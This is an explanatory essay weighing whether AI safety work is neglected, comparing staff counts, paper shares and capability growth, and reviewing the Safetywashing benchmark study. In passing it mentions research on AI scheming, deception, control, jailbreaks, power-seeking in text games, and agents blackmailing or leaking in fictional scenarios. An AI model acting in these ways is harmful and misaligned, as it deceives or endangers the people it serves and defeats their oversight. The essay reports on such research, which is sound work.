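# Is AI safety neglected? How to judge the attention that AI developers and the public give it

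## What the claim of neglect says

AI safety is work meant to stop artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Some of it is technical, such as testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon or looking for ways to catch a model that deceives its users. Some of it concerns rules, such as the conditions under which a company may release a model. Over the past decade a growing number of researchers and donors, and lately some heads of AI companies, have argued that this work gets too little money, staff or time. They usually call it "neglected", a word that covers several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

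The term "AI safety" has a narrow and a broad sense. The narrow sense covers severe risks from advanced AI, such as people losing control of a very capable system or attackers using one to kill on a large scale. The broad sense also includes fairness, privacy and reliability, for example whether a hiring tool discriminates or a chatbot leaks personal data. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a circle of nonprofits that mainly fear existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or future, now has a near-monopoly on the term. Someone who audits loan software for bias does safety work only in the broad sense, so a headcount means little unless we know which sense it uses. Alignment is the part of safety that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values and intentions.

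Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They do both safety and capabilities research, and some projects count as both. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they liked. This is an alignment technique, but it is also much of what makes a chatbot worth paying for. Anyone comparing safety with capabilities research has to decide which category it belongs in.

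### Three claims behind one word

The claim that AI safety is neglected may mean one of three things. The size claim is that few people work on AI safety and little money is spent on it. The pace claim is that safety work grows more slowly than AI itself. The need claim, which is stronger than either, is that safety gets fewer people and less money than the danger calls for.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
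|---|---|---|
| Size: few resources go to safety | Low counts of staff, papers or money, under a stated definition | Counts that stay large even under the narrow definition |
| Pace: safety grows more slowly than AI | Safety's staff, money or computing power growing by a smaller yearly factor than the same input to AI development | Safety's share of those inputs holding steady or rising |
| Need: safety gets less than the danger calls for | A credible estimate of serious danger, plus useful work that stalls for lack of people or money | Signs that the danger is small, or that more money would buy little |

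People often conclude that AI safety needs more people because the field is small, without noticing that this also depends on how dangerous they think AI is and how hard they think it will be to make safe. A few hundred people might be ample if the problem were minor or if a handful of good methods would solve it, but they might also be far too few.

The claim about pace is also separate. Safety work could grow faster than AI for years and still fall short because it started from so little, or it could grow more slowly and be enough, because a good method for testing or training models can be used on every later model with little extra work. People therefore disagree about whether safety work has to keep pace with AI at all, and comparing growth rates cannot resolve that disagreement.

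### From cause rankings to "nobody's on the ball"

The vocabulary comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out by evidence and argument where time and money do the most good. They rank causes partly by neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem receives, usually relative to its size. AI ranked high in the 2010s. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued for funding work on risks from advanced AI, partly because few others were funding it. The claim was mostly about how small the field was, and it came from people choosing between causes. A donor who expects the first few grants in an empty field to do more good than the thousandth in a crowded one has reason to look for empty fields.

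Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the need claim to a wider public in *The Precipice* (2020). As a rough personal judgement, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next century at about one in ten, higher than for any other single risk in the book. He also wrote, in a comparison that people still repeat, that humanity spends more on ice cream each year than on making sure that its own technologies do not destroy it. The comparison covers all such technologies, including engineered diseases, so it is weaker evidence about AI in particular than its frequent use suggests. Ord also argued that humanity's power had outgrown its wisdom, which resembles a pace claim but doesn't include growth rates.

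In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, compared about 300 alignment researchers with some 100,000 researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind modern AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) The 300 came from someone else's estimate, which Aschenbrenner thought plausible "if we're counting generously". The 100,000 was a guess, prompted by the 30,000 people who attended one machine learning conference in 2021.

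The resulting ratio of roughly 300 to 1 compares two poorly matched groups. The larger number includes everyone in machine learning, most of whom have never worked on a frontier model, while the smaller one counts only specialists in one kind of safety. The essay, published on the site For Our Posterity, gives higher proportions inside the companies. OpenAI had about 7 people out of some 400 staff on its scalable alignment team, which worked on how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Anthropic had perhaps 20 to 30 out of a little over 100 working on alignment and on interpretability, the study of how models work inside. The essay's ratios therefore range from about 1 in 300 to about 1 in 4, depending on who is in the denominator. These figures describe early 2023, and the staff counts have changed since.

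Aschenbrenner's argument relied more on the quality of the work than on the numbers. Current techniques depend on people judging what a model does, which fails once a model proposes plans too complicated for anyone to check. Aschenbrenner found hardly anyone working directly on this problem. Some researchers did abstract theory far from real models, while others refined methods that he thought would predictably stop working.

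People who cite the essay often leave out that Aschenbrenner did not blame the companies, saying that OpenAI would gladly have hired more alignment researchers but there were too few good ones. They also tend to leave out its optimism. Aschenbrenner put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next 20 years at about 5 percent and thought alignment was a solvable problem. Aschenbrenner took the lack of progress so far as almost no evidence to the contrary, because the effort had been too small to build GPT-4, let alone to align something beyond it. The essay's proposed remedy was an effort worth billions of dollars, modelled on the American programme that sped up covid vaccines. Aschenbrenner also expected society to react strongly once the danger became visible, as it had to covid within a few weeks in early 2020, so the neglect the essay describes might well be temporary.

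Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the pace claim in an essay on September 12, 2026. He urged the industry to slow the improvement of its models so that safety measures could catch up, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call, but President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. Later that autumn Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to an Associated Press story on WSOC-TV, even a short delay might matter because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The pace claim concerns a shortage of time, which counts of staff or dollars don't measure.

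### How fast AI is moving

The pace claim requires comparing a growth rate for AI with one for safety. Several growth rates are available, and they measure different things.

The most widely cited measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs AI models on the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or increase roughly tenfold in a year. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours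 on a newer and harder set of tasks.

A test needs answers that a computer can check, and much real work does not produce them. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes this objection at length, arguing that horizons measured on benchmarks greatly overstate what models do inside companies, and that the gap is widening. The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* give the objection some support. In October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests that they succeed half the time on tasks of a few hours, far short of 27 hours. Still, the agents had completed only 23 percent in March, so their performance is rising, as it is in METR's charts, though its level is lower than those charts suggest.

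METR's other recent figure comes from a study of one company, Anthropic. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR's researchers studied the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. They tracked the scores of Anthropic's models, including some it had not released, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the scores had climbed 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The researchers ruled out faster growth in training compute (the computing power that goes into training a model) as the cause. Their best guess, which they called uncertain, was that the staff's use of AI for research accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

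It is hard for an outsider to judge how far to trust the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. The researchers also warned that the speed-up might hold only for well-specified tasks, and Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives their wider range for the true speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times.

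Saying that something improves twice as fast also requires a unit that means the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no such unit, because benchmark scores and task lengths are related to capability but not identical to it. When they rise steadily, capability may be rising quickly or slowly. A tenfold increase in task length is therefore not a tenfold increase in capability, and dividing it by the growth in safety staff gives no meaningful ratio.

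Computing power avoids this difficulty, because chips can be counted. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the rate for 2023 at roughly sixfold, so growth has slowed but is still very fast. That estimate covers only new chips. For the world's total stock of AI chips, Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Both numbers measure an input to AI, whereas METR's measure results, and much of the hardware is used to serve customers, not to build new models.

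A fair test of the pace claim compares inputs with inputs, and one developer has published some of the data needed. OpenAI reports that the workweeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026. Over a full year, that rate would mean about 2.4-fold growth, close to Epoch AI's figure for new chips. The data are self-reported and cover only eight months, and growth picked up after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Safety also had the largest absolute increase of any major research area at OpenAI, but that doesn't show that it grew fastest in proportion. Still, this kind of evidence counts against the pace claim, at least for OpenAI in that year.

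A believer in the pace claim could accept all of this and still argue that time is short. If AI helps build its successor, the next model arrives sooner and can do more of the work on the one after that. Rodriguez notes that each round leaves less time to verify that a model is safe before it helps build another. More staff can make up for some of the lost time by running more tests at once, but they can't do much about tests that can't start until the model exists. The same AI tools might speed up safety research too. How much of that research they can take over is an open question, and much of the disagreement depends on the answer.

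## Counting the people who work on AI safety

Testing the size claim takes a count of the people who work on AI safety, but nobody keeps a register of them. Anyone who wants a total has to list the organisations, estimate how much safety work goes on at each, and add up the estimates. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), the amount of work one person does full-time, so two people who each spend half the week on safety make one FTE.

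Deciding who counts as an AI safety worker is harder than adding up the total. An engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb recipes and a theorist who studies whether a future system would resist being switched off both do a kind of safety work, but a count of researchers may include only the theorist.

### Two counts, three years apart

Stephen McAleese counted the people working in the whole field in 2022 and again in 2025. Both times he published the list of organisations behind the total so that other people could correct it, and they did.

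In 2022 he counted people working on AI safety in the narrow sense, which leaves out topics such as self-driving cars and biased algorithms. He took the numbers from organisations' own staff pages where he could, then from people who worked there, then from the names on publications and forum posts, and last from LinkedIn's employee data. He estimated that about 300 people worked in technical research and 100 in other research, mostly on policy and governance. This was more than most earlier estimates, which ran from about 50 technical researchers in 2020 to between 100 and 200 in 2022. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours had also estimated about 300 people in total, but with a 90 percent interval from 100 to 1,500, which probably better reflects how uncertain such numbers are.

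Readers then went through the list almost line by line. One argued that the non-technical total, then 93, should be about 55, because several institutes on the list did little work on AI safety as McAleese defined it. McAleese struck out two organisations and cut Epoch AI and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge from 10 people each to 4. He also added people he had missed, and the total stayed near 100. Another reader noticed that he had counted some researchers twice, once as authors on a forum for alignment research and once as employees. McAleese looked up the forum's recent authors and replaced his guess with a count of about 80 people who were not on any organisation's staff list, including independent researchers, some academics and people in training programmes.

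For the 2025 count, McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites himself. He estimated each one's FTEs from its team page, LinkedIn and published work, and described the final figures as intuitive guesses. The technical list has 70 entries, and those still active have 620 FTEs. The largest are the British government's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic and the research group Apart with 40 each, METR with 31 and Google DeepMind with 30. The other list covers policy, governance and advocacy, and has 45 organisations with 489 FTEs. He rounded the totals to 600 and 500.

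### How fast the field grows

Dividing a later total by an earlier one and taking the nth root, where n is the number of years between them, gives the yearly growth factor. The field grew from 400 to 1,100 people in three years, a factor of 2.75. The cube root of that is about 1.40, or growth of about 40 percent a year.

| Group | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
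| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% | 3 years |
| Policy, governance and other work | 100 | 500 | 71% | 1.3 years |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | 2.1 years |

At the same rate, the total would be nearly 1,700 by December 2026, though that extrapolates from two rough points. Most of the people added since 2022 are in the second row, where the meaning of the count changed most. McAleese had cut the Leverhulme Centre's figure to 4 people in 2022, but his 2025 list gives it 25. A researcher there commented that perhaps a quarter of those 25 did work relevant to the risks of very advanced AI, and McAleese agreed that he could lower the figure. The 2025 list also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 15 people each, and both work on many questions besides severe risks. Some of the fivefold rise therefore comes from a shift from the narrow sense of safety toward the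 broad one.

The technical row has a different problem, which is that McAleese's 2022 list missed many organisations. It had about 20, while the 2025 list has nearly 40 that already existed in 2022, so part of the apparent doubling comes from a more thorough search the second time. But about 240 of the 620 technical FTEs are at organisations that started in 2023 or later, which no search in 2022 could have found. The 2025 list also includes almost nobody from the group of 80 outside the organisations, which makes its total too low by comparison. I don't see a way to work out the net effect of these errors from the published lists, but I would be surprised if technical staff had not grown substantially.

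McAleese also fitted a curve to the technical data, going back to 2010, and got growth of 21 percent a year. This figure deserves less weight than the simple calculation, because he lacked historical staff numbers and assumed that every organisation had always been its 2025 size. The model therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year since its founding in 2010. It also gives about 50 people in the whole field in 2015, but a reader who was around at the time recalled at most 30, and McAleese agreed that the model was too high. Overestimating the early years lowers the estimated growth rate. His 2022 estimate instead assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from zero, and gave 28 percent a year.

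All of these rates are low next to the ones for AI itself. Technical safety staff took three years to double, while METR's time horizons now double every 3.6 months, a rate that would produce ten doublings in three years. Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. But no field of research adds people that fast. One reader of the 2025 count compared staff with staff instead, noting that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and that the yearly number of machine learning papers had roughly doubled every two years. The reader concluded that capabilities research was growing by perhaps 30 to 40 percent a year. If that is right, technical safety research was slowly falling behind, and the safety field as a whole was about keeping up. Comparing staff with staff gives much weaker evidence for the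 pace claim than comparing safety staff with computing power.

### Safety staff inside the companies

McAleese's lists include 85 technical FTEs at the frontier developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in 2025, only a small part of the field. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a much larger figure in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. The companies had declined to give her their numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work.

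It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or a little over 3 percent. The column, which also ran as Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, puts 119 of them at Anthropic. Glass.ai deliberately counted broadly, including people with the generic title "member of technical staff", temporary "fellows", and even participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. It also defined safety broadly, covering security and the prevention of harm to users' mental health as well as alignment.

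OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said that the estimates were too low, and all declined again to supply better ones. Anthropic was the most specific, saying that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. That could well be true, because job titles at these companies often don't show what people work on, and a search of public profiles can't identify an engineer who spends most of the week on monitoring tools but whose profile mentions only "research". Even if Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, though, their share would still be only about 7 percent.

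These numbers can also go out of date within months. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by late 2026 Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards and was moving more than 100 others. Anyone repeating Olson's exercise now would have to decide whether an engineer who moved from model training last month counts as a safety researcher.

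Counts of OpenAI's safety staff vary widely depending on such decisions. In 2022 McAleese put the technical safety staff at 10, up from an initial estimate of 5. That year an OpenAI researcher estimated that about 100 people worked on capabilities research, 30 on alignment research and 15 on policy research. McAleese's 2025 estimate was 15 technical safety staff and another 10 people in governance. In 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that about 200 people work on safety at the company (*About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, 2026).

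OpenAI did hire between the two counts, but growth is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 15 and 200. Kolter's total included the people who build guardrails and run evaluations, the team behind the company's safety framework, the alignment team, the group that writes the rules for model behavior, and investigations teams. Much of this work is product safety, which keeps today's chatbot from doing harm. McAleese tried to count only teams working full time on technical safety research or interpretability. Both counts are reasonable, so a critic who cites 15 and a spokesperson who cites 200 could both be telling the truth.

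The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has tried to get AI companies to answer using a common definition. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), it sent nine companies a questionnaire asking them to name their teams that focus mainly on technical safety research and give the approximate number of technical FTEs. To address several of the problems above, it listed examples of what counted, such as interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, and asked companies to separate product safety from longer-term research and count each person once, under their primary team.

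Five companies returned the questionnaire, but only one gave a number. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered "10+" for its Safety Center, which it said works on product safety, so this number doesn't include longer-term research. OpenAI named two leaders and listed subteams. Anthropic named its alignment, interpretability, red-teaming and safeguards teams "and more", and Meta named two teams. None of the three said how many people worked on these teams. Google DeepMind returned the questionnaire but has no published answer to this question. xAI did not take part, and the index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

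Olson takes the companies' silence as a sign that safety might not be the priority they claim. A more innocent explanation is that a company that believes safety is everyone's job may think any single figure misleading, or may not want to help rivals by revealing staff numbers. But the institute asked only for an approximate number under a stated definition, and a company that thinks outsiders have undercounted its staff could correct them by publishing its own count. Until one does, outsiders have to choose between estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

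### What to compare the count with

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a commentary, estimates that top AI companies employ on the order of 5,000 researchers. This group is a closer match for safety researchers than Aschenbrenner's 100,000 people in machine learning, but the estimate is also rough. It rests partly on the 1,135 contributors named in Google's report on its Gemini 1.5 model, and companies such as Anthropic and xAI publish too little for a proper count.

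With 5,000 company researchers, McAleese's 600 technical FTEs come to about one safety researcher for every eight, whereas Aschenbrenner had one for every 300 or so. The treaty's commentary also cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to build a frontier model. Safety researchers outnumber that group four to one, but this comparison is no fairer than Aschenbrenner's ratio, because it counts only the best few people on one side and everybody on the other.

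The same unevenness exists within safety research, and a headcount doesn't reflect it. A reader of the 2022 count brought up Price's law, a rule of thumb that half of a field's output comes from the square root of its number of contributors. By that rule, 20 of 400 people would do half the work, and doubling the field to 800 would raise that number only to about 28.

McAleese had used a different rule for research output, Lotka's law, fitting it to posts on the alignment forum:

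Y = C / Xⁿ

Y is the number of people who have written X posts, C is the number who have written one, and n sets how quickly Y falls as X rises. With C at 80 and n at 2.3, about 80 people write one post, 16 write two and 6 write three. If the field doubles, C doubles and so does every other group, including the most prolific authors, so total output doubles too.

This follows from the formula only if newcomers are spread across the range in the same way as the people already there. Newcomers may be lower in the range if the most able and motivated researchers joined first, or if new people have to wait for the attention of a few experienced mentors. They may also be higher, since a field that has become better known and better paid can attract people who would never have considered it in 2015.

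## Measuring safety's share of AI research papers

Counting papers is another way to measure the attention that AI safety gets. It includes work by people whom headcounts of safety organisations leave out, such as a professor who mostly works on image recognition but writes one paper on jailbreaks, the tricks that get a chatbot to break its own rules. The share of AI papers that deal with safety is also relevant to the pace claim, because it rises only if safety research grows faster than AI research as a whole.

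Calculating the share requires deciding which papers are about safety and which count as AI research at all. Tens of thousands of papers come out each year, too many to sort by hand. Some researchers search for keywords, which is quick but misses papers that use other words. Others train a program on examples that people have labelled, or give each abstract to a language model with written instructions. All of these methods depend on a definition, and a small change to it can reclassify many papers. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback fits both safety and capabilities research. By a rough count, there were 25 preprints about it (papers posted online before peer review) in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Counting them all as safety research would make the field seem to grow very rapidly, while counting none would leave out some real alignment work.

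### The older estimates

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines AI safety research broadly, as work on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world use with few harmful side effects. This includes robustness, explainability, bias, alignment, monitoring and testing. ETO normally leaves out privacy-preserving machine learning, arguments about what fairness means, and work that only makes models more accurate, even though accuracy can make a system safer. Staff at the centre labelled articles using this definition, and ETO built a classifier from their labels.

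ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2 percent of all AI research with English titles and abstracts. The number published each year rose 312 percent over the period, or about 33 percent a year, but AI research as a whole also grew. The average safety article received 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article, so the small share doesn't mean that the rest of the field ignored the work.

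Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) gave a similar estimate of 1 to 3 percent in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, and used it to argue that companies should invest more in safety. The figure spread widely because Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are pioneers of modern AI and the journal *Science* published the paper in 2024. The research literature has changed a great deal since the estimate was made.

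### The AI Safety Research Tracker

The AI Safety Research Tracker, released in 2026, covers every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. Its builders gave the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers to a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which sorted them into four classes:

- AI safety, meaning risks from frontier models and from misalignment
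- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

This definition is much closer to the narrow sense of safety than ETO's, because bias and reliability have their own classes. The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects and scored, on a seven-point scale, how central safety was to the paper. The builders published the model's reasoning for every safety paper, so readers can check those decisions.

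The model classed 2,328 papers as safety research, 4.2 percent of the total. The yearly figures matter more than the average.

| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
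| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 row leaves out NeurIPS, but safety's share is similar at all three conferences, so adding the missing papers probably won't change the 2026 share much. Between 2023 and 2026 the number of accepted papers almost doubled, while the number of safety papers rose tenfold. This is better evidence against the pace claim than any of the headcounts. The old figure of 2 percent is also too low for these conferences today, when about one accepted paper in twelve is about safety.

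Nearly half of the safety papers are about interpretability (657) or alignment training (457). The next largest subjects are adversarial robustness (298), or resistance to inputs designed to fool a model; red-teaming (286), in which researchers attack a model to find its flaws; safeguards (199); and scalable oversight (164), the supervision of systems too capable for people to check. Adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

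Some of the subjects most relevant to losing control of AI have very few papers. The tracker lists 55 on tests for dangerous capabilities, 34 on scheming and deception, and 9 on control, the study of how to get useful work out of a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers. It lists 5 on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them. Scheming, control and model organisms together have 48 papers in eight years, fewer than one in a thousand. Someone who worries mainly about AI escaping human control could accept the rise to 8.3 percent and still consider the amount of research on that risk tiny.

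Safety's share also depends on where the class boundaries are drawn. Interpretability counts as safety, but the neighbouring class includes explainability, which tries to give reasons for a model's outputs, and the two are hard to tell apart from an abstract. If the model had put every interpretability paper in the other class, safety's share over the eight years would have been 3.0 percent instead of 4.2.

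### Who writes the papers

The builders also searched the full text of the safety papers for links to a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text they could retrieve had one (about 16 percent). The 2019 share rests on very few papers, but the 2026 share is clear enough to show that most of the growth has come from people outside the organisations that effective altruists and AI companies built up to work on safety. A headcount that starts from a list of organisations would miss most of these people.

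Some of these outsiders probably work in China. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly review by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 812 papers from China and 394 from the United States on responsible AI, a broader category than AI safety, at six conferences in 2025. A year earlier, China had 322 and the United States had 788. A reversal that large in one year is a reason to be careful with the exact numbers.

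MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, led 48 of the papers with a known link. The Montreal institute Mila led 46 and Google DeepMind led 42. Counting any co-author puts Google DeepMind first with 107 papers, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, and the next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10. The builders estimate that their search missed about a tenth of the affiliations, so the true share of papers with a link is somewhat higher than 16 percent.

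### What conference papers miss

Much safety research never reaches a major conference and appears only as a preprint, workshop paper, company report or blog post. For example, the tracker has 9 papers on control from eight years of conferences, but *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, part of a 2025 review of the field, lists 22. Some subjects with few papers in the tracker may therefore have more research than its counts suggest.

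Safety's share of the companies' own output is also hard to measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title, but warns that the share's connection to what really matters is doubtful. Companies choose what to publish, and they have more reason to keep a training trick secret than a safety finding. Safety could therefore make up a much larger share of their publications than of their research.

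Classifying papers by title and abstract also makes the results depend on how authors frame their work. A robustness paper that would have said "reliability" in 2019 might say "safety" in 2026 because the word has become fashionable, and a language model could then classify it differently. The published totals don't show how much of the rise this explains. The tracker also doesn't score papers on their relevance to existential risk, because its builders found that language models judge this badly and that people often disagree about it.

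### Why Stanford's count looks flat

Stanford HAI used a keyword search to count papers on responsible AI at the same three conferences, at AAAI, which is also a general AI conference, and at AIES and FAccT, which specialise in ethics and fairness. The number rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,278 in 2024 and 1,521 in 2025. In 2025, these papers made up about 8 percent of the total at each of the four general conferences. Stanford HAI describes this share as flat since 2019, although AAAI's fell from around 13 percent in 2024.

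Both sources' figures are about 8 percent, but the match is a coincidence. Stanford's category covers privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety, and its share has stayed about the same, while the tracker's narrower category grew from almost nothing.

Even Stanford's "security and safety" topic doesn't match the tracker. It had 162 papers in 2019, when the tracker had 9, and 641 in 2025, when the tracker had 744 from half as many conferences. The 2019 gap is most likely because Stanford's keywords include papers on fooling image classifiers or protecting models from attack, which the tracker's instructions classify as reliability. By 2025 the tracker was counting many interpretability papers that Stanford would classify as transparency. Security and safety fell from 47 percent of Stanford's topic labels in 2019 to 37 percent in 2025, so by this measure safety didn't gain share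 even within responsible AI. If "safety" is used in the broad sense, it is fair to say that its share of research has hardly changed.

### Are safety papers about safety?

A rising share of safety papers would mean less if many of them were capabilities research under another name. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safetywashing* that this happens often. They use the term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. This can happen because a team is known for safety work, a company wants to look responsible, or a researcher wants a grant.

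Their evidence comes from benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare models. They took 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and rescaled the scores so that each benchmark had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. A model's capability score is

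s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where z₁ to z₁₂ are its rescaled scores and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights. This one number captured about 71 percent of the variation among the chat models.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They repeated this with training compute in place of capability, using the 21 models that had a compute estimate. They called any correlation below 0.4 low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average.

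| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in oversight research | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
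| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful, power-seeking play in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Around half of the benchmarks had high correlations. A company could raise its score on ETHICS or TruthfulQA just by training a bigger model, then advertise the result as a safety improvement. The correlation can also depend on the metric. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. Calibration correlates with accuracy at 0.20 when measured by root-mean-square calibration error, but at 0.96 when measured by the Brier score. The Brier score adds the squared calibration error to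 a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so a more accurate model gets a better score even if its calibration is no better.

The bottom rows of the table show that more capable models were more sycophantic and had more knowledge useful for building weapons, so scaling made these problems worse. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that bigger models won't solve. This advice is not a reason to think that safety needs less work.

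### Replies and later tests

The researchers summarized the study in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* and discussed it with readers below the summary. One reader doubted that correlation was the right measure, because if all models score nearly the same on a benchmark, nobody can advertise a big advance on it, even if the small differences correlate closely with capability. One of the researchers replied that they hadn't thought very closely about this choice, and that the spread of scores was a more natural way to make the point.

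Another reader raised the more serious problem that newer models are more capable and have usually had more safety training, so capability and safety could rise together even if the benchmark measured safety perfectly. The correlations with compute don't rule this out, since newer models also tend to use more compute. The researcher agreed that the correlations depend on the models and benchmarks chosen and might not last, but defended them as a practical starting point for working out which problems will remain as models grow.

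Later tests give the study partial support. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models misuse dangerous capabilities, safety had a correlation of only about 0.10 with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models as agents, meaning systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Scores on two knowledge tests had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks, but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. Adding newer models changed the last two correlations to −0.16 and 0.34, though the changes were within the margin of error. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks among seven models also vanished when the researchers tested 18. Correlations from small sets of models, including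 the 26 in *Safetywashing*, may therefore be unreliable.

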